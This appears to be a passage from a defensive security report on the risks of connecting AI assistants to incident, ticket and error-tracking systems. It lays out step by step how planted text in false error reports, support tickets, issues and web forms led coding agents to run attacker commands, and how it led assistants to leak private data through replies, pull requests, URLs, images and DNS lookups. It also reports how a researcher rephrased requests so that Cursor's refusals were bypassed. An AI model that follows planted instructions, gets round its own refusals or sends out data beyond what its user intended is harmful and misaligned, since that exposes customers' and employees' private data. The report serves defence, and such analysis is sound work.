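The key that reads everything gives her only 3% more incidents than her own token, but her colleagues chose to keep all 58 of those extra incidents from her. The effect is larger across the company. If we count each private incident that each employee can read, the total for the 50 employees is 430 with their own tokens. If everyone can use the assistant with the shared key, each employee can read all 60 private incidents, and the total rises to 3,000, about seven times as many.

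Allowing the key only in a private channel for Pellworth's two administrators and six security team members would reduce the number to 8 × 60 = 480. Those eight people already have 360 of these combinations through their own rights. The other 120 arise because each security team member would also be able to read the 20 complaints about staff. Anthropic plans an additional check that would close this gap by letting Claude act only when both the channel's settings and the requesting user's own permissions allow it.

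The count supports using employees' own tokens. The overnight agent should probably have a read-only key without access to private incidents. It would miss those incidents, but most alerts that need sorting overnight are ordinary.

Even under this arrangement, the support worker's token covers 1,942 incidents, though her question may concern only one. Some of the ordinary incidents contain passwords or customer details that nobody thought to make private. A token with an administrator's rights still covers all 2,000, so administrators benefit most from a second, less powerful account for everyday questions.

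### Hiding a tool does not weaken the token

When an administrator removes a tool from the assistant's list, the model can no longer request it by the usual route. This prevents many mistakes, but the token still grants the same access.

With PagerDuty's local server, an engineer stores her user API key in a settings file on her computer. If she leaves the write flag off, the assistant has no tool for closing an incident. But if she is allowed to close incidents, her key may still allow it, and any program that can read the file can use the key to call PagerDuty directly. A coding assistant that can run commands and edit files on her computer might even restart the server with the flag on.

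A general-purpose tool can also bypass the restriction. Elastic's connector has one action for resolving incidents and another that calls any tool on PagerDuty's server by name. If an administrator hid only the first, an agent could still use the second to resolve incidents.

Grafana's *Enable and disable tools*, which the company now marks as documentation for an older version, explains that read-only mode removes the tool for querying SQL databases. People normally use this tool to read data, but it passes the model's query to the database unfiltered, so a query could change data if the database credential allows it. Administrators can restore the tool, but Grafana advises them to do so only if they know that the credential is read-only.

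Limiting the credential itself is safer than hiding tools from the assistant. PagerDuty's *Remote MCP Server Setup* notes that scopes on the hosted server limit which tools will succeed. An assistant without the required scope might still see a tool for closing incidents, but the server would refuse the call. Datadog, a monitoring service, has both kinds of control. Datadog explains that a setting in the connection address leaves out named tools. Anyone who can edit the address can remove that setting. Microsoft's guide to connecting its own agent describes separate MCP read and write permissions on Datadog's keys. Editing the address doesn't change these permissions.

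A supplier can also enforce tool limits on its own server. ServiceNow checks permission to run a tool separately from the roles that govern the caller's access to data. Pellworth should ask each supplier where it enforces a restriction, then test the restriction by calling the forbidden operation directly with the same credential.

### Scopes do not control where data goes next

A scope for reading incidents determines whether the incident tool returns a record, but it doesn't limit what the assistant may do with the record afterwards. None of the permissions in incident.io's list specifies where data may be sent.

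Suppose one of Pellworth's personnel managers asks the assistant to summarise a private complaint and post the summary for the other manager. Her token for the incident tool lets her read the complaint, and her token for the chat service lets her post in both the managers' private channel and the company-wide one. If the assistant chooses the wrong channel, all 50 employees can read about a complaint that only the two personnel managers and two administrators could open in the incident tool.

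Both services have acted within their permissions. The incident tool's server received a valid request to read, and the chat service received a valid request to post. The chat service has no information that the text came from a private incident, because the incident's access rules aren't sent with it. Pellworth could remove the assistant's permission to post, but then the assistant couldn't post harmless summaries either.

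Controls on network destinations help only partly. Claude Tag blocks traffic to websites that an administrator hasn't allowed, so it would stop the assistant from sending the complaint to an unknown site. But the administrator has to allow the services that staff want Claude to use, and a private record can still reach the wrong people within one of those services. To prevent that, a system has to track where the text came from and apply a rule before the assistant sends it on.

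Access changes don't affect copies made earlier. If an engineer makes an incident private an hour after declaring it, a timeline that the assistant has already fetched may remain in its conversation history.

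## How can text in a ticket or error report steer the assistant?

Administrators can control which records an assistant reads, but they have much less control over who writes them. Some text in an incident system comes from people who have never worked for the company or signed in to its services, and any of them could attempt an indirect prompt injection.

### Who writes incident data

| Writer | How the text gets in | What the writer needs |
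|---|---|---|
| A customer | Emails the support desk, which opens a ticket | An email address |
| A website visitor | Sends an error report using the public key in the web page | A browser |
| A user of the monitored software | Enters something that causes an error, and the software logs it | Ordinary use of the software |
| Someone probing the company's servers | Sends a request, and the server logs part of it | An internet connection |
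| The maker of a software component | Writes messages that appear in the company's logs | A company that installs the component |

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* explains that many companies automatically copy tickets from customer-support systems such as Zendesk into Jira, where their developers track work. An email to a support address can then appear among a developer's tasks before any employee has read it.

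Logs can contain text written by people as well as by software, because a program that fails usually records the input that caused the failure so that a developer can reproduce it. Shah (2026) points out in *LogJack*, a test of AI debugging agents, that any user who can trigger an error can therefore put chosen text into a company's cloud logs without access to its cloud account. Text can also enter the logs through replies that the program receives from other companies' services.

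Attackers also write to security logs simply by attacking. Whoever makes a web request supplies its parameters and the text identifying the browser, and both may appear word for word in the log. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes an AI system for investigating intrusions, recommends that designers treat telemetry as partly written by the adversary. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) assumes an attacker who has no credentials or internal network access and knows only that a language model reads the logs somewhere. Even a failed break-in at Pellworth would leave log entries, and a security assistant would probably read them because the attempt looked suspicious.

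### A genuine record can contain an attacker's words

When Pellworth's assistant fetches an error report, the server checks the access token and the client connects to the correct server. The report is in the database, and its text hasn't changed since it arrived at 3:14 p.m. It could still describe a crash that never happened, because the checks establish who is reading the record and which system holds it, but not who wrote the text or whether that person was honest.

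Protecting logs against tampering doesn't help, because it preserves the attacker's text along with everything else. Deleting odd-looking text can hinder an investigator who needs to know exactly what the attacker sent.

Copying can also hide where text came from. Suppose a stranger sends a false report to Pellworth's error tracker, and an engineer pastes its message into an incident timeline, in an entry under the engineer's name. A colleague then quotes the message in the outage review. If the assistant reads only the review, it receives the stranger's sentence in a document that two employees wrote. Telling the assistant to ignore outsiders' text would help little, because the quoted sentence has no label showing its origin.

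### Why incident work makes this worse

An instruction to run a command looks normal in an incident record, though it would look strange in a restaurant review. Engineers write down the commands they ran and link to *runbooks*, which are written procedures for dealing with known faults. The assistant is often asked to find a remedy in this material and apply it, so a false remedy appears to be exactly what the engineer asked for.

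Shah's tests show how much a planted command's disguise can affect whether a model runs it. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to run a command openly labeled as an override in all five trials, but in another case it ran a command that cited an invented operating procedure, again in all five trials. When Mistral's Devstral 2 ran a planted command, its output included the justification "The resolution is documented in the logs."

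The assistant's assigned task also affects whether it follows planted instructions. When Shah told eight models that they could investigate and fix problems, the models ran the planted command in 0% to 86% of trials, depending on the model. When they were told to report their findings and not to carry out fixes, the rate was below 2% for seven of the eight. The test agents had general command-line tools, and Shah's software intercepted the commands before they could take effect. An attacker would be able to do less through a production assistant with fewer tools.

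Planted text can mislead even an assistant that has no tools. *Poisoning the Watchtower* considers an assistant that can only classify events, write summaries and recommend responses. An attacker could still try to get an intrusion labelled harmless or left out of the summary. If Pellworth's on-call engineer relied on that summary to decide whether to wake the security team, the attacker might gain several hours.

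An assistant with tools can do the damage itself. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers used crafted requests to plant misleading telemetry. AI agents managing groups of servers read the telemetry and compromised those servers.

### The Agentjacking study

In June 2026, Tenet Security, a company that protects AI agents, demonstrated an attack that goes all the way from a public website to a developer's computer. *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (Tenet Security, 2026) calls this attack *Agentjacking*. The attack uses Sentry, an error tracker like the one at Pellworth, and a *coding agent*, an AI assistant that can edit a developer's files and run commands.

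Sentry gives each project a key called a Data Source Name, or DSN, which lets software send in error reports. A website has to include this key in the code it sends to visitors, because a visitor's browser reports the crash. Anyone can read that code, so the key can't be secret. Sentry accepts this because the key allows its holder to submit reports and not to read them. The attack proceeds as follows:

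1. The attacker opens a company's website and copies the Sentry key from the page's code.
2. The attacker uses the key to send Sentry a false error report. Sentry asks for no password or other credential.
3. The attacker formats the text so that Sentry's MCP server returns it with the same kind of headings and layout as Sentry's own repair advice. One part appears to give the solution.
4. A developer asks a coding agent to deal with the project's unresolved errors, and the agent fetches the false report through MCP.
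5. The agent runs the command in the supposed solution on the developer's computer, with the developer's permissions.

The attacker only has to wait for the developer to make an ordinary request, and never contacts the developer or breaks into Sentry.

Sentry's MCP server supplies the text, and the agent runs the command through its separate command-line access. A read-only Sentry token therefore wouldn't prevent the attack, because the agent only needs to read from Sentry. Removing the agent's command-line access would prevent it. Pellworth's assistant has no command line, so it couldn't run the attacker's code, but a false report might still lead it to misuse the incident tool or the chat service.

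Before coding agents existed, someone who abused a Sentry key could fill the tracker with junk and perhaps waste developers' time. Connecting an agent makes the same key more useful to an attacker, even though Sentry has granted no new permission. An administrator reviewing either product's settings might not notice the added risk, because each product is working as intended.

### What Tenet tested and what it inferred

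Tenet reported three main figures, which measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | What a reader can't conclude from it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,388 | Organisations with a valid public key through which an outsider could submit a false report | That all of them use a coding agent connected to Sentry |
| More than 100 | Agents that acted on a planted report | That an attacker stole anything from their owners |
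| 85% | Tenet's success rate in tests with popular coding agents | That an attack on an average exposed organisation would succeed 85% of the time |

The 85% rate covers Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. It is good evidence that the technique worked reliably under Tenet's conditions, but it can't be the share of exposed organisations that Tenet reached. Even if each of the hundred-odd agents belonged to a different one of the 2,388 exposed organisations, they would represent only about 4% of them. That 4% isn't a success rate, because an exposed organisation may have no agent that reads its error reports. For the same reason, 2,388 is an upper limit on how many of these organisations an attacker could reach in this way.

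Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that assistants at more than 100 organisations, including a technology company worth about $250 billion, ran a test package that Tenet controlled and had placed in a public software library. That count is the strongest part of the study, because the agents belonged to real organisations. The test showed that an outsider could get code of their choice onto those machines.

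Tenet inferred the theft of credentials from this result. The inference is sound in principle, since a program running with a developer's permissions can generally read the same passwords and access keys as the developer's other programs. There is also some direct evidence that valuable credentials were accessible. 商傳媒's *AI 程式開發工具 Claude Code 遭「代理劫持」 數千企業資料恐外洩* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that the researchers found live keys for Amazon's cloud service in one hijacked Claude Code environment. When CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* appeared, it was still unclear whether any criminal had used the technique.

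The same Taiwanese report extends the warning to Datadog, PagerDuty and Jira when an agent connected to them can run commands. This is plausible because the cause isn't specific to Sentry. Datadog, for example, also has a public key that lets websites send in errors (TechSpective, 2026). But Tenet's figures come from false Sentry reports, so they don't show how often the attack would succeed through a PagerDuty alert, which reaches the agent by another route and in another format. *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (Coker, 2026) describes a related technique that Tenet announced in August, which also uses fake reports to exploit an agent's trusted access.

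Tenet has a commercial interest in these results. It launched publicly on 17 June, eight days after publishing the study (Riley, 2026, *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents*). OECD's *Tenet Security Launches to Prevent Malicious AI Agent Actions in Enterprises* (2026) adds that the company had raised $6 million for technology that predicts and blocks harmful actions by agents. Tenet's study concludes that the attack can now be caught only in the agent while it runs, which is where Tenet's product works. Tenet also released Agent-JackStop, a free tool intended to make Claude Code and Cursor harder to hijack.

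This interest gives little reason to doubt the demonstration, which other researchers can repeat with a Sentry project and a coding agent, but more reason to question Tenet's claim that no existing security control detects the attack. Tenet argues that firewalls and similar products look for unauthorised behaviour, whereas every step of the attack uses granted permissions. That explains why those products might miss it under their usual settings. But a developer whose agent asks before running each command has a chance to refuse, and a company can block downloads of unfamiliar packages.

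Running the agent in a *sandbox*, a closed environment with limited access to the rest of the computer, should also reduce the harm. A sandbox isn't meant to change what the model decides, and CPO Magazine reports that sandboxed agents still read and acted on the planted instructions. The harm depends on which files, credentials and network connections the command can reach from inside the sandbox, so a sandbox that holds the developer's cloud keys does little to protect them.

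### Why a warning to the agent failed

Tenet also told the agents, in their standing instructions, to treat tool output as untrusted, but they still ran the code. Barak Sternberg of Tenet told TechSpective that when an agent encounters what looks like a real fault, it reasons towards a repair and treats the planted command as the result of its own investigation. On his account, the warning about outside data then has no effect because the agent no longer connects the command with its source.

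This is one possible explanation of the agents' behaviour. Another is that an agent might recognise that the advice came from Sentry and still treat it as reliable, because the developer told it to use Sentry to find the fault and it could do no useful work if it distrusted everything there.

Shah's instruction not to carry out fixes was much more effective on most models than Tenet's warning. The two tests used different agents and planted texts, so their results aren't directly comparable. A likely reason for the difference, though, is that a model following Shah's instruction only has to recognise that it is about to change something, while a model following Tenet's has to work out which parts of its plan came from a stranger and whether the stranger's advice might be right this time. A company could use Shah's instruction for an assistant that only writes reports, but not for an agent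 whose job is to repair software.

### Sentry's reply

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June, six days before publishing. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to attempt a fix at the root, which it called "technically not defensible", according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Sentry added a filter that blocks one piece of text from Tenet's demonstration. CPO Magazine, also relying on Tenet's account, reports that Sentry recommended *middleware*, software between the error tracker and the agent, as the only defence.

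Sentry has a strong case on the main point. It can't make the key secret without preventing visitors' browsers from reporting crashes. It also can't reliably tell a forged crash report from a real one, because a real error message can contain almost anything, including commands. Removing everything that resembles an instruction would leave developers with worse error reports. Nor can Sentry see what an agent does after receiving a report, or whether the agent has access to a command line. Sternberg doesn't dispute Sentry's position, though he told TechSpective that it doesn't release anyone from responsibility.

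The filter looks like only a stopgap. It stops an attacker who copies Tenet's text exactly, but an attacker can change the wording. Sentry also controls how its MCP server presents a report, which its argument about forged crashes doesn't cover. The planted text was convincing partly because the server returned it looking like Sentry's own advice. Sentry could remove the formatting from every field that an outsider can fill in, return those fields separately and keep its own advice where no visitor can write. This wouldn't fix the root problem, because a model might still follow a plainly worded instruction in an error message, but the instruction would no longer look like Sentry's advice.

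Some evidence supports this kind of cleaning. In the server experiment described in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a filter that took account of the telemetry's structure blocked the attacks without harming the agents' normal performance. Those agents managed servers and didn't use Sentry, and blocking the attacks in one experiment doesn't guarantee success against an attacker who knows how the filter works. Even so, the result suggests that a supplier can do more than block a single phrase, so Sentry shouldn't have stopped there just because it couldn't solve the whole problem.

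### The earlier attack through Jira

Zenity Labs demonstrated an earlier form of the attack on 1 August 2025, using a Jira ticket and Cursor, an AI code editor. In its example, a company's support desk copies customers' emails into Jira. An attacker emails the support address, and a developer asks Cursor to deal with the resulting ticket. Zenity calls this a "0click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open a link or file from the attacker, although the developer still has to direct Cursor to the ticket.

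Zenity's researcher first wrote a ticket that asked for access keys stored with the company's code. Cursor refused, saying it shouldn't search for or expose sensitive data. The researcher then replaced the name of the secret with a harmless everyday word and described what the secret looked like. Cursor searched the code and found a sign-in token. It could have sent the token out in a ticket comment or a web request.

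A second test targeted dummy cloud credentials that the researcher had stored elsewhere on the developer's computer. Cursor rejected several attempts to obtain them but complied when the researcher presented the search as encoded troubleshooting information. A setting called External-File Protection was on, but it didn't stop Cursor from reading the files. The credentials stayed on the computer because the researcher had switched off *auto-run*, a mode in which Cursor acts without asking for approval each time. Zenity concluded that Cursor would have sent them automatically if auto-run had been on.

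The refusals show that the model's safety training had some effect, but that effect depended too much on the attacker's wording. Cursor refused a request for keys but complied when the attacker called the same string of characters something else. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) concludes that written safety instructions in an agent's setup are useful but can't fully secure it. Snyk sells security software and used the case to present a new feature of its free scanner, though Zenity's test supports the same conclusion.

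Cursor's makers replied to Zenity that this was a "known issue". They advised users to review each MCP server and connect only those that access trusted content. They also recommended using a setting to list files that Cursor should ignore. The advice about trusted content is difficult to apply to incident data, because a support desk exists to receive messages from strangers. A company that followed it strictly couldn't connect its customers' tickets to Cursor.

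By June 2026, Tenet's attacker could use a false error report that recommended a repair instead of asking for a secret. Carrying out repairs was the agent's job, so the model had less reason to refuse. A successful attack also gave the attacker more, because code running on a developer's computer can look for any secret there, whereas Zenity's attacker had to describe a particular secret in the ticket. Tenet's attack was also easier to repeat. Zenity's method depended on a company linking its support desk to Jira, but public error-report keys let an attacker using Tenet's method send the same report to thousands of Sentry projects.

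The evidence also became stronger, because Tenet's code ran at organisations Tenet didn't control, whereas Zenity had tested its own installation of Cursor, with dummy credentials in the second test. Some models had become more resistant by then. In Shah's tests with planted logs in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command as written. But two months later Tenet hijacked Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. A company therefore can't assume that an agent is safe because a model from the same maker did well in another researcher's tests.

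## How does private data get out?

Planted text can make an assistant look up private records, but the attacker gains nothing until those records reach a place the attacker can read. Security engineers call this step *exfiltration*, the transfer of data to someone who is not entitled to it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an agent is open to this kind of theft when it meets three conditions:

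- It can read private data.
- It reads untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have supplied.
- It can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls this combination the *lethal trifecta*. His claim that an attacker can "easily" trick such an agent is slightly overstated, since Cursor refused several of Zenity's requests before it complied. Theft by planted text needs all three conditions, so removing any one of them prevents it, however persuasive the text. The conditions are most useful as a checklist, because an administrator can often tell from the settings whether each one holds, but can't predict how a model will respond to everything a stranger might write.

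Pellworth's assistant meets all three conditions if it may write as well as read:

| System | Private data | Text from strangers | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support desk | Customers' details and complaints | Tickets | Replies to customers |
| Incident tool | Timelines and private incidents | Copied complaints and log entries | None, if only staff can read it |
| Error tracker | Crash reports | False crash reports | None |
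| Chat service | Staff discussions | Whatever staff paste in | Messages, if outsiders share a channel |

An attacker can steal data through an assistant connected only to the support desk. Connecting the incident tool to the same assistant gives the attacker much more to steal, even though the incident tool cannot send data out itself. Willison criticises MCP for encouraging users to mix tools from different sources, because no single supplier can then protect them.

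The assistant's job often makes one of the conditions unavoidable. Teaching slides from UT Austin give the example of an agent that reviews code from strangers. Its whole task is to read untrusted content, so its operator has to remove either its access to private data or its ability to send data out. The same applies to an assistant that answers support tickets.

### The Atlassian ticket attack

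Three days after Willison's post, researchers at the network-security company Cato Networks published a demonstration on a ticket system. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, used Jira Service Management, Atlassian's product for support desks, and the MCP server that Atlassian had recently announced. The attack proceeds as follows:

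1. The attacker submits a ticket through a company's support portal, as any customer could. The ticket contains instructions for an AI assistant.
2. A support engineer uses an assistant, such as Claude Sonnet, to process the ticket.
3. The assistant fetches the ticket through Atlassian's MCP server and follows the instructions with the engineer's permissions.
4. It reads internal records in the company's *tenant*, its separate area within Atlassian's shared online service. These can include tickets that the attacker has no right to see.
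5. It writes what it found into the attacker's ticket.
6. The attacker opens the ticket and reads the reply.

The assistant follows the attacker's instructions using the engineer's permissions, which makes it a confused deputy. The attacker never connects to the MCP server. Cato calls this technique "Living Off AI".

Permission to reply to a ticket is permission to send data out of the company, because a support desk sends its replies to outsiders. Here, the assistant reads from Atlassian and writes to Atlassian, both of which the engineer's job requires, and Atlassian then shows the reply to the customer. No data goes to a suspicious website, so an administrator who checked only whether the assistant could browse the web would miss this route.

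The assistant had to read untrusted content because customers write the tickets. The company could have limited its access to private data by giving it a token that covers only support tickets, though an engineer often needs other customers' tickets to recognise a known fault. The route for sending data out was the easiest of the three to remove. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, recommends that a person confirm any reply an attacker could see before the assistant posts it. At Pellworth, the assistant could draft the answer in a staff-only note, and the support worker could send it after checking that it contains nothing about anyone else.

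Cato, which sells a product that can enforce such a rule, recommends blocking or raising an alert on any MCP call that creates, adds or edits something. Blocking every such call would close this route, but it would also prevent the assistant from leaving harmless notes for staff.

Internal notes carry some risk too. Waizel and colleagues imagine an attacker who takes over a business partner's email account and files a feature request from it. When a product manager uses an assistant to answer the request, text planted in it makes the assistant add a comment to every open Jira issue, with a link to a fake internal page. If an employee clicks the link, the page installs malware that steals their credentials. Cato didn't demonstrate this version. If it worked, the data would leave from the employee's computer, so a ban on replies to customers wouldn't prevent it.

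The main demonstration shows that the route exists, but Cato gives no success rate. Cato also used a web search to find many companies with Atlassian support portals. These companies are only possible targets, because a public portal doesn't show whether the company's staff use an AI assistant.

In June 2025, Willison couldn't tell whether Atlassian had responded with a fix. He doubted that it could fix much, because he considers any MCP server that combines all three conditions insecure by design. Waizel and colleagues also describe a pattern rather than a flaw in one supplier's product. Atlassian customers therefore can't rely on a software update to prevent this kind of leak, and have to check which records the assistant can read and whether it can reply to outsiders.

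### The Supabase database key

A similar attack can work through an agent's access to the database that holds the tickets. Supabase provides databases for app developers, and its MCP server lets a coding agent query them. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a scenario from security researchers at General Analysis. A company keeps its customers' support messages in one table and its access tokens for other services in another. An attacker sends a support message containing instructions for the agent. When a developer asks Cursor, a coding agent, to list the latest tickets, it reads the message, looks up the tokens and adds them to the ticket as a new message. The attacker then reads the tokens in the ticket.

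Supabase's *row-level security* is a set of database rules that decide which rows each user may read or change. These rules would normally keep a customer away from other people's data. In the scenario, Cursor used a key whose role is exempt from them, so the database applied that role's permissions instead of the customer's.

In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase accepts that anyone who connects an agent to live data without further safeguards risks a leak. But it objects that no Supabase customer had reported a leak through MCP, and that MCP doesn't "bypass" row-level security, which stays fully in force. It then concedes that the server ran with higher privileges in this case. The second objection accurately describes how the database works, but it doesn't change the result, because the key was exempt from the row-level security rules.

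If the developer had chosen read-only mode, Cursor couldn't have added a message to the ticket, because the server would have run every query as a database user who can't write. But Cursor can have other tools in the same session, and Zenity's test on Jira pointed to web requests as another way for it to send out a secret. Both Willison and Supabase warn that read-only mode leaves a serious risk.

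Supabase also tried to make the model ignore planted instructions. It wrapped query results in a warning not to follow commands inside them, and experimented with a second model that looked for dangerous content. Supabase said these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, so in September 2025 it advised developers never to connect agents to production data (the live data of a running service). A development database with invented customers contains no private data for planted instructions to expose.

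In May 2026, Supabase still told developers never to connect the server to production data. That advice was hard to follow during an outage investigation, because the evidence is usually in the live system. By November, Supabase allowed a connection when the task requires production evidence, provided that developers limit access to one project, use read-only mode, reduce the set of tools and run the narrowest query that will answer the question. The new advice is more realistic, but its safety depends on developers choosing those settings. The sample connection address in the documentation doesn't turn on read-only mode or limit the agent to one project.

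Supabase's server can now ask for confirmation before it runs a database command that it recognises as destructive. This probably wouldn't catch the attack, since adding a message to a ticket isn't destructive. The developer's coding agent may also ask the developer to approve each call, and Supabase recommends leaving that setting on. A developer who reads the request would have a good chance of noticing that a question about tickets had led to a query on a table of secret tokens.

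### Private data in a public repository

GitHub stores software projects in *repositories*, which can be public or private. Anyone can report a bug in a typical public repository by opening an *issue*, so its issue list is incident data that strangers can add to. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that begins with such an issue.

Invariant's researchers set up a demonstration GitHub account with a public repository and several private ones, and planted instructions in an issue on the public one. The account's owner then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus and connected to GitHub's MCP server, to look at the open issues. Claude read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it into a *pull request*, a proposed change to the public repository's code. Anyone could read the pull request, which contained the names of private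 projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

Anyone could see the data leaked in this attack, so it was exposed even more widely than in a reply to a ticket. Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the theft. However, Invariant points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

The private data was the simplest condition to remove. If the token had covered only the game's repository, the agent could have read nothing that wasn't already public. Invariant proposes a more flexible rule that lets the agent work with a public or a private repository, but only one per session. A session that starts with the game's issues then can't move on to a private project. The rule has to be enforced outside the model. Invariant sells a product that does this, but Pellworth could apply the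 same idea without it by handling private incidents in a separate conversation with different connections.

Invariant doesn't consider this a flaw in GitHub's server code, and argues that GitHub can't solve the problem alone. GitHub has since added three protections that cover different parts of the attack.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a check that scans tool calls involving public repositories for passwords and access keys. The check is on by default, though a user can override a block. It can stop only data that looks like a credential, so it would miss a salary or a customer's complaint written in ordinary prose.

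In December, GitHub (2025) began removing invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues and pull requests before the model receives them. This helps when a bug report looks harmless to a person but contains hidden text that the model would read. It doesn't remove instructions written in visible text.

The December release also added Lockdown mode, an optional setting that hides text in public repositories written by anyone without permission to change the code. This removes most of the untrusted content, but also the bug reports that ordinary users submit, so it doesn't suit an agent that sorts those reports.

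Lockdown mode later turned out to have a fault. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that when several people used the same server, it remembered the first user's identity and access rights and applied them to every later user. The server could then treat a stranger's text as safe and pass it to the model. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* advises operators to update to version 1.1.2, which fixes the fault. Huang and colleagues found the same type of mistake in many MCP servers, but in this case it weakened a feature that GitHub had added to make agents safer.

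*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026), a July 2026 report, describes the same problem in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing code and development tasks. Hidden instructions lead coding agents to sensitive data with a developer's permissions. This makes the attack harder to spot but doesn't add a new way to get data out. A careful employee who reads the page before calling the agent may see nothing wrong, which is another reason to strip hidden text.

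### Web addresses and images in Atlassian's Rovo

An assistant that can open web pages can send data out without posting anything. A web address can contain extra text after the site's name, such as a user's search query. If the assistant adds a ticket's contents to an address and opens it, the site's owner can read them in the site's logs, even if the page is blank.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published in August 2026, demonstrates a leak through Rovo, the AI assistant that Atlassian builds into its own products. A user uploads a document that looks like a guide to organising work but contains hidden instructions, then asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, Atlassian's product for shared documents, adds what it finds to the attacker's web address and opens it without asking for approval. If the user reopens the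 conversation later, they see the suggested ticket updates but no sign of the theft.

The attack worked even when an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation. Rovo could no longer search the web, but it could still use the tool for opening search results, which would open any address, including one Rovo had just generated. An administrator could reasonably have believed that the setting removed the third condition, and could only find out by testing whether Rovo could still open a page.

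PromptArmor, which assesses the risks of AI products, used an uploaded file in its demonstration but says that a support ticket would also work. It reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May. Atlassian thanked the company and assigned a case number, but didn't reply to follow-up messages sent over more than two months. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings.

Rovo also displays images in its answers, which gives an attacker another way to get data out. To show an image from another website, an application requests it from that site's address. If planted text makes the model include an image whose address contains private data, the application sends out that data when it tries to display the image, without the user clicking anything. According to Zenity, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this with Microsoft's Bing assistant in June 2023. Two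 years later, Aim Labs used an email to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot in an attack called EchoLeak. Suppliers have therefore known about this method for years, but some still release products that are vulnerable to it.

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes another attack on Rovo. A link could fill in Rovo's chat box, so an attacker could send an employee a link containing instructions. One click ran the instructions in the employee's signed-in session, without a warning. Data could then leave through Rovo's research agent, which could browse websites and carry out several steps by itself. Atlassian could remove the untrusted content in this case without harming Rovo's main purpose, because a company doesn't need outsiders to write its employees' questions.

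Varonis, a data-security company, learned what Rovo could reach partly by asking it for a list. This is weak evidence because a model's description of its own abilities can be wrong, but Atlassian's catalogue does offer connectors to more than 50 other platforms. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, confirms that Atlassian has fixed RovoBlast, but not that it has fixed the problem PromptArmor found. Atlassian could stop links from filling in the chat box and still leave Rovo able to open an attacker's address after reading a planted document.

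Varonis advises companies to disconnect systems that Rovo doesn't need and to keep legal, personnel, financial and incident-response records out of its reach. This is safe advice for incident data, but a company that follows it can't use the assistant for the work this kind of tool is supposed to speed up. A company could instead keep only security incidents away from Rovo and turn off its browsing agent, which Varonis also suggests for teams that don't use the agent.

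### Domain-name lookups in Salesforce's Agentforce

Suppliers often respond to these attacks by letting an agent send data only to a list of approved web addresses. An attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, got around such a list. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that Zenity Labs published the flaws on 24 September under the name SalesBleed.

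The attack begins with Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that puts a public form on a company's website and turns each submission into a sales record. An attacker hides instructions in the form. When an Agentforce agent routinely processes the record, it follows the instructions and queries the company's customer data. In its demonstration, Zenity requested company names and deal sizes, but the agent's query tool could typically reach accounts and contacts as well.

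The data left through the *domain name system* (DNS), which computers use to look up a website's numerical address before connecting to it. A lookup for any name within an attacker's domain can reach a DNS server that the attacker runs. If that name contains a customer's name and the size of a deal, the attacker receives both with the lookup, even if no page loads. Salesforce's Trusted URLs control was supposed to remove links to unapproved sites from the agent's output, but Zenity's technique evaded it.

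Zenity reported the flaw to Salesforce in June, and Salesforce finished closing the gap in the link control that let data out on 18 August. A company that uses Agentforce could also limit the private data its agent can read. An agent that sorts new sales enquiries may need to check whether the sender is already a customer, but it has little need to list every deal.

An earlier flaw called ForcedLeak let attackers use the same public form. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10. Noma Security reported it to Salesforce in July 2025. By September, Salesforce had released a fix that stopped agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, according to TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*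 (April 2026) reports that Capsule Security found leaks through public forms in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and that the two companies patched them.

Researchers extracted data from Agentforce through public forms three times in about a year, and Salesforce patched the product each time. Willison saw other vendors respond the same way in 2025. Blocking the route the data took is a reasonable emergency fix because it is quicker than training a model to ignore planted text, but it doesn't block other routes, as SalesBleed showed when it evaded a control on links.

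### The exit routes compared

| Exit route | How the data leaves | Who can read it | Where researchers described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | The assistant adds the data to a ticket | The customer who opened the ticket | Atlassian's MCP server, Supabase |
| Public repository | The assistant proposes a code change containing the data | Anyone | GitHub |
| Web request | The assistant opens an address containing the data | The owner of the website | Rovo |
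| Image | The application tries to load a picture from an address containing the data | The owner of the website | Rovo, Microsoft 365 Copilot |
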